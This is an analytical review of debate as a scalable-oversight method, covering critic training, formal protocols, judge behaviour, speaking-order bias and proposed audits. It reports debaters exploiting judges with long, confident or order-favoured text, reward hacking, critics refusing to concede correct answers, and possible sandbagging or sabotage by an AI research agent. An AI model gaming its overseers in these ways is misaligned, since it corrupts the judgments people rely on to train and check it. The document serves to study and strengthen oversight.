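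The results partly support the deterrence argument. The accuracy figures are for the solver's first answer, before any criticism, so the benefit would remain if a developer removed the critic after training. The solver trained with a critic also did not develop the habit of inventing approval. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than having no critic, which suggests that criticism alone isn't enough.

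But it is less clear that accurate criticism deterred the reward hacking. In one variant, the researchers weakened the judge and instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. Yet the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in a debate with the usual instructions. Training with a critic also used a quarter of the learning rate used without one, and only half of each batch trained the solutions, so slower learning may have delayed some of the reward hacking. The peaks come from three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate the certainty of the difference. Training with shuffled criticisms would help separate these explanations.

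The researchers also warn that debaters can exploit the judge. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers think such exploitation is probably the default outcome of debate training. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the exploitation of length, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything. Its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, whether or not the solution was right.

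Another experiment suggests that the link between critic and judge was weak. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers trained it with the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

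A reply from the solver did not help the ordinary judge, but it did help a weakened judge that could not reason before its verdict and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's accuracy held up best when it saw both a criticism and a reply, and worst when it saw neither. The solver's replies were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, so the benefit is not good evidence that the judge was responding to the substance of the replies.

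Even in a debate that Kenton and colleagues present as an effective critique, the criticism may not have changed the judge's verdict. The critic correctly points out that an equation has only one real root where the solver needs three, and the judge rules against the solver. But the judge also works through much of the same algebra itself, and only a rerun without the criticism could show whether it would have reached the same verdict anyway.

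### What the formal protocols assume about the judge

Theorists have designed debates in which the judge has much less to check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the solver writes out every step of its work, the critic disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. Suppose a solver reviewing research on caffeine and learning excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes that estimate, human raters examine the study, and the solver wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. Under certain conditions, the number of human judgments needed stays the same no matter how long the work is.

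The raters never read rhetoric, so a debater can't win by writing more or sounding more confident. But *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that the proofs define what is correct by human judgments. The protocol tolerates random variation between raters, but a mistake that most of them share counts as the truth. Its designers leave open the problem of a judge who is wrong on some questions.

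Zhang and colleagues' own model, in which a person questions a single system, allows for mistakes in checking. A true claim has to pass every check. If there is a 98% chance on each check that the system answers adequately and the person checks the answer correctly, the chance that a true claim passes ten checks is only guaranteed to be at least 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

A critic may also know that a claim is false without being able to find the error. Suppose a solver claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the claim is false, but finding the factors could take far too long. The solver divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The critic has to pick a range to attack and will probably pick the wrong one. This kind of argument is called an obfuscated argument.

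In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives each of the solver's subclaims a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. The solver then picks a subclaim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks the subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judges how far off the critic was. If one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which, the critic can give each subclaim that a range contains no factor a 10% chance of being false. The solver gains little because it can't point to a serious mistake in those estimates.

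This also affects deterrence, which depends on how often training exposes a false claim. If the critic chooses at random among *q* subclaims in each of *d* rounds, it finds a single hidden error in about one debate in *q^d*, or one in a thousand with ten subclaims and three rounds. Under the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as *ρ^d*, where *ρ* measures how strongly small errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. If *ρ* is 4, *ρ^d* is 64 for three rounds. A solver with a correct argument may still lose if the argument is too sensitive to small errors in its subclaims, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

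Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, giving right answers earns the most reward on average over many debates, but the judge can still get some questions wrong. The final round again relies on accurate human judgment.

Whether models would learn the honest strategy is a separate question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that oversight research should focus on both what debate can teach a model and which answers it can certify. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), models with one billion parameters trained in prover-estimator debate settled into strategies that exploited the critic or conveyed little information. These small models sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

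Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. Their plan continues debates and retraining while the agent is in use, because its behaviour could change in new situations. A debater might also deliberately hold back good counterarguments during training. One check they suggest for this is to train the critic further against an unchanged solver and see whether the solver's reward falls.

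Buhl and colleagues' argument assumes that human judges make only limited systematic errors, and that any model standing in for them has only limited systematic error relative to the humans it imitates. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias. They propose trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to secure, and do not yet know how small the judges' systematic error would have to be.

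## Whether judges use what the debaters say

Few studies of judged debate swap one speech for another and rerun the judge. Most compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy in some other condition, and the meaning of the result depends on which condition that is:

| Baseline | What the judge gets | What the comparison with debate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question | The total effect of the debaters |
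| Answer only | One model's answer, without speeches | The effect of all the speeches |
| Consultancy | One model's case for one answer | The effect of adding an opponent |
| Opening statements only | The answer and the critic's first assessment of it | The effect of the rebuttals |
| Belief before the debate | The question, and later the debate | How far the judge moved during the session |

Consultancy is the usual baseline, but it is easy to beat. Researchers normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always agrees with the consultant scores only 50%. A debate could improve on that without telling the judge anything, if the two sides' arguments cancelled out and left the judge with its own opinion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Open consultancy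 is a fairer baseline because the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself.

### Debates about a hidden text

In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge saw only in short quotations. Human judges reached 88% accuracy in this kind of reading test, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). A judge who can't see the text has little information except what the debaters reveal, so a clear gain in accuracy is good evidence that the judge used what they said.

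Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The models are now long out of date. When the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than alone, though reading the text itself was better still. The results were mixed on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse.

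Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Letting the judges reason before their verdict tended to make them less accurate. The researchers suggest that when weak judges work through the question themselves, they disregard better arguments from the debaters. Swapping the speeches would have tested this explanation.

### Debates about code, logic and mathematics

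Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found larger gains in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). A solver answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic decided for itself whether to agree. After both spoke again, a weaker model from the same family accepted or rejected the answer. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the solver defended its answer without a critic.

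The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", F1 combines precision *P*, the share of those verdicts that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \text{macro-}F_1=\tfrac12\big(F_1^{\text{right}}+F_1^{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

The researchers preferred macro-F1 to accuracy because most of the answers were right. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.8 out of 100.

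In a post they rewrote in June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics:

| Task, debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
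| Code, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three rows. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain for the large Qwen pairing on code to 7.3 points, so the May paper gives a range of 7 to 16. It reports no gain on the other two code pairings, where the upper limits of the 95% intervals are at most about four points. With mathematics included, it reports gains on five of the eight pairings.

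The mathematics results are less impressive when compared with the answer-only column. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 75.0 with the answer alone, 68.2 with the solver's defence of it, and 74.6 with a full debate. The critic seems to have undone the harm from the solver's speeches, but the judge did about as well with only the answer. In the first three rows, by contrast, debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

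Those gains did not come from extra text alone. On code, instead of a critic, the researchers added a second consultant who defended a separate answer. This made no significant difference with the large Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points with the small one.

A stronger judge benefited less from the critic. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge on code, the score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score after debate hardly changed. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points, and its interval included zero. The critic's content was largely redundant because the stronger judge could find most of the errors itself.

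### What the rebuttals changed

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect on macro-F1 in the May experiments. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues conclude that one independent criticism gives most of the benefit at a lower cost, though they did not test whether rebuttals help in training.

The rebuttals did affect the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B. Adding them changed 132 of its 988 verdicts on code, 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. A split this uneven is almost certainly not due to chance, so the rebuttals made this judge more likely to accept answers. Its error rate fell by only 0.2 points, because it accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

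### Checking the critic or copying it

To see how the judges used the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and label whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program on an example. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Qwen3-4B did so in 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. When there was a critic, these two judges mostly summarised its criticism.

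In one debate, the solver's program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge then drew up a table that wrongly showed the program as having a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues say that debate needs a critic that is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and a judge that checks the criticism. Neither condition held in the two failing code pairings. Even if the judge had checked every criticism, it might have gained nothing, because the critic was no better than the judge alone. Five pairings are too few to show which of these two problems explains the failures. No human checked the labels, and a judge's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

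The June post is more sceptical about the successful judges too. The judge's recall was much lower when the critic was wrong:

| Debaters and judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Elasky and colleagues infer that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic. That inference seems too strong, because a judge that always copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. The gap between the columns also overstates the critic's influence, since critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, where the judge would do worse anyway. A direct test would replace a critic's correct assessment with an equally confident wrong one and count how often the judge follows it.

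Telling judges to distrust the solver's defence and trace the code themselves, as the original prompt did, is not a reliable remedy. With that prompt, the large Qwen judge sometimes reported a bug in a correct program that both debaters had approved.

### Whether the judge only became stricter

A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. Judges tend to agree with a lone consultant, and macro-F1 is lower for one-sided verdicts even when the judge is guessing. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 50% of answers at random has a macro-F1 of 50, while one that accepts 90% at random has about 40. Debate could therefore look like an improvement just by making the judge less agreeable.

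Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted answers as often as the real ones did. For the large Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those rates would score 49.8 and 48.7, so the difference in acceptance rates accounts for about one point of the 14. They also used Youden's *J*, the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. It is zero for any judge that guesses, however often it accepts. Debate had a significantly higher *J* than consultancy on all five pairings where the researchers had reported a gain.

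This doesn't quite settle the matter, because a judge with some real ability can raise *J* merely by moving from a very lenient standard to a moderate one. But it would then reject more right answers, and in the three successful pairings from May the judges did not:

| Debaters and judge | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy then debate | Right answers rejected, consultancy then debate |
|---|---|---|
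| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 16.0%, then 8.7% | 3.5%, then 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 18.3%, then 8.3% | 0.8%, then 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 27.7%, then 18.5% | 2.5%, then 0.8% |

The percentages are shares of all the answers judged. Since one kind of error fell sharply and the other did not rise, these judges became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The same reader pointed out that this is not adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree with the solver. The researchers accept this. They did not instruct their critics to mislead anyone, so the results provide little evidence of how a judge would respond to a debater that argues for a wrong answer in order to win.

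### Human judges who changed their minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave debaters fixed sides and measured what each judge believed beforehand. Their five experiments with human judges included 507 people. The questions concerned ten technologies that most people know little about. One was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single model instead.

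The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The gain after debate was statistically significant (*p* = .028). Consultancy changed the minds of 43% of judges, compared with 25% for debate, but about as many changed for the worse as for the better. It also raised judges' confidence more than debate did.

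The 16-point gain is probably too high. In two of the other experiments, judges also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points (95% interval 5 to 16).

If the changes between judges' first and second answers go beyond what second guesses would produce, something in the session influenced the judges. In the pooled data, 58 judges changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. About equal numbers had started out right and wrong, so random second guesses should have produced roughly equal changes in each direction. The debaters' arguments could have moved these judges towards the right answer, but so could the extra time to think, or any text that reminded them of what they already knew about the technology.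 The data can't separate these explanations, because no group answered twice without reading anything or read a debate about an unrelated subject.

In one condition that comes close to such a control, another 89 judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Of these judges, 58.4% were right, almost the same as the 57.6% of judges who were right when answering the question they had read about, though the interval for the difference is wide (−15.0 to 13.3 points). Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It could equally mean that the arguments about the particular question mattered less than a general fact that both debates conveyed, such as that supersonic airliners had existed. Debates about a different technology would help separate the effect of relevant content from that of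 reading any debate.

### AI judges with beliefs of their own

AI judges in the same study did not benefit consistently. These are their accuracies when the researchers had not told them what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
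| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 is not statistically significant, but its accuracy fell by a similar amount after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%, and that decline is significant (*p* = .041). Most of these models probably knew the facts from their training, so an honest debater had little to teach them, but a dishonest one could still mislead them. Their situation differs from that of a judge who can't see the text, which may explain much of the contrast with Khan and colleagues' results.

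The average change was again near zero because some judges became more accurate and others less. The researchers told the judges, copies of Claude Sonnet 4, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each technology. After a debate, overall accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% in the first group and raising it from 11% to 21% in the second.

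A judge may tend to defer to a single advocate, but when it hears two, it can side with whichever already agrees with it. However, the debate shifts for Claude were small and not significant for either group. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told judges both to answer from their assigned point of view and to revise it for good reasons, so some of the differences may reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

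### Speaking order

If a verdict depends on the substance of the arguments, speaking order should not affect it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Most of these debates also had a bias planted on one side. In the 72 debates without a planted bias, the figures were 75% and 32%.

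In the debates without a planted bias, judges chose the first speaker 75% of the time when that speaker was right and 68% of the time when it was wrong. Being right therefore raised the first speaker's win rate by about 7 percentage points, while speaking first raised the correct side's win rate by 43 points, from 32% to 75%. Both estimates are rough because there were so few debates, but the order effect is far too large to be chance.

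AI judges can instead favour the second speaker. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates on moral and other contested questions, and did so in nearly every pairing of models when the debaters took turns. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that taking turns made no significant difference to accuracy, but that judges often preferred an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in other formats. An overseer therefore has to measure the effect of order for each judge and format.

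### Persuasiveness and the debaters' own beliefs

The proposal for debate assumes that honesty is an advantage, and the 2025 study gives this some support. Carro and colleagues first asked four models for their own views on 145 questions, then had them argue both sides. All four won more often when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without being shown which model wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's view as clearer and more relevant.

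The judge may already have shared the debaters' opinions. Language models often have similar views, so a debater defending its own view may also have been defending the judge's. The judge chose the same side in about 85% of repeated debates on the same question, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. One side of each question may also have been easier to argue. Asking the judge for its opinion before any debate would have helped distinguish these explanations.

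### Checks to run before relying on a debate

Elasky and colleagues recommend a small audit before using debate to reward a model. On a sample of tasks with known answers, the overseer tests whether the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge checks the criticism. If the critic has no advantage, longer debates are unlikely to help.

The sample's labels also need checking. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Flaws in the benchmark caused this result. Of its 1,140 tasks, 646 had at least one flaw, such as a test that contradicted the instructions, so some of the answers labeled wrong were right.

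An audit of this kind still relies on reading the judge's explanations. Changing the speeches and rerunning the judge gives stronger evidence:

| Change to the debate | What a judge that follows the substance should do |
|---|---|
| Swap the order and labels of the speeches | Support the same answer as before |
| Remove the rebuttals, then the critic's opening | Change its verdict mainly where the missing speech made a valid point it could not find alone |
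| Replace the criticism with one of similar length about another question | Return to the verdict it gives when it sees only the answer |
| Cut the criticism down to its decisive point, such as the input that breaks the program | Keep its verdict |
| Remove the decisive point but keep the length and confident tone | Stop treating the criticism as a reason to reject the answer |
| Have the critic attack right and wrong answers equally hard | Reject the wrong ones much more often |

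Each of these tests needs identical reruns for comparison. To show that a change made no meaningful difference, the overseer also needs to set a margin in advance. Swapping the order works best when the debaters write their speeches at the same time. If they took turns, the second speech answers the first, so reversing them makes the exchange incoherent, and the debaters have to hold a new debate in the other order.

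The last check in the table is the most important for oversight and the hardest to run well. A critic may argue weakly against an answer it rates as correct, which would make the judge look better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it is. Using several critics and training one of them to win whichever side it is assigned would make the test harder to pass.

An overseer can also use the swap during normal operation. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to the judge in both orders. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that randomising the order gave about the same average accuracy with half as many judgments. That is enough for comparing methods, but position can still decide some individual verdicts. When a single verdict matters, the overseer can run both orders and send the case to another judge if the two verdicts differ.
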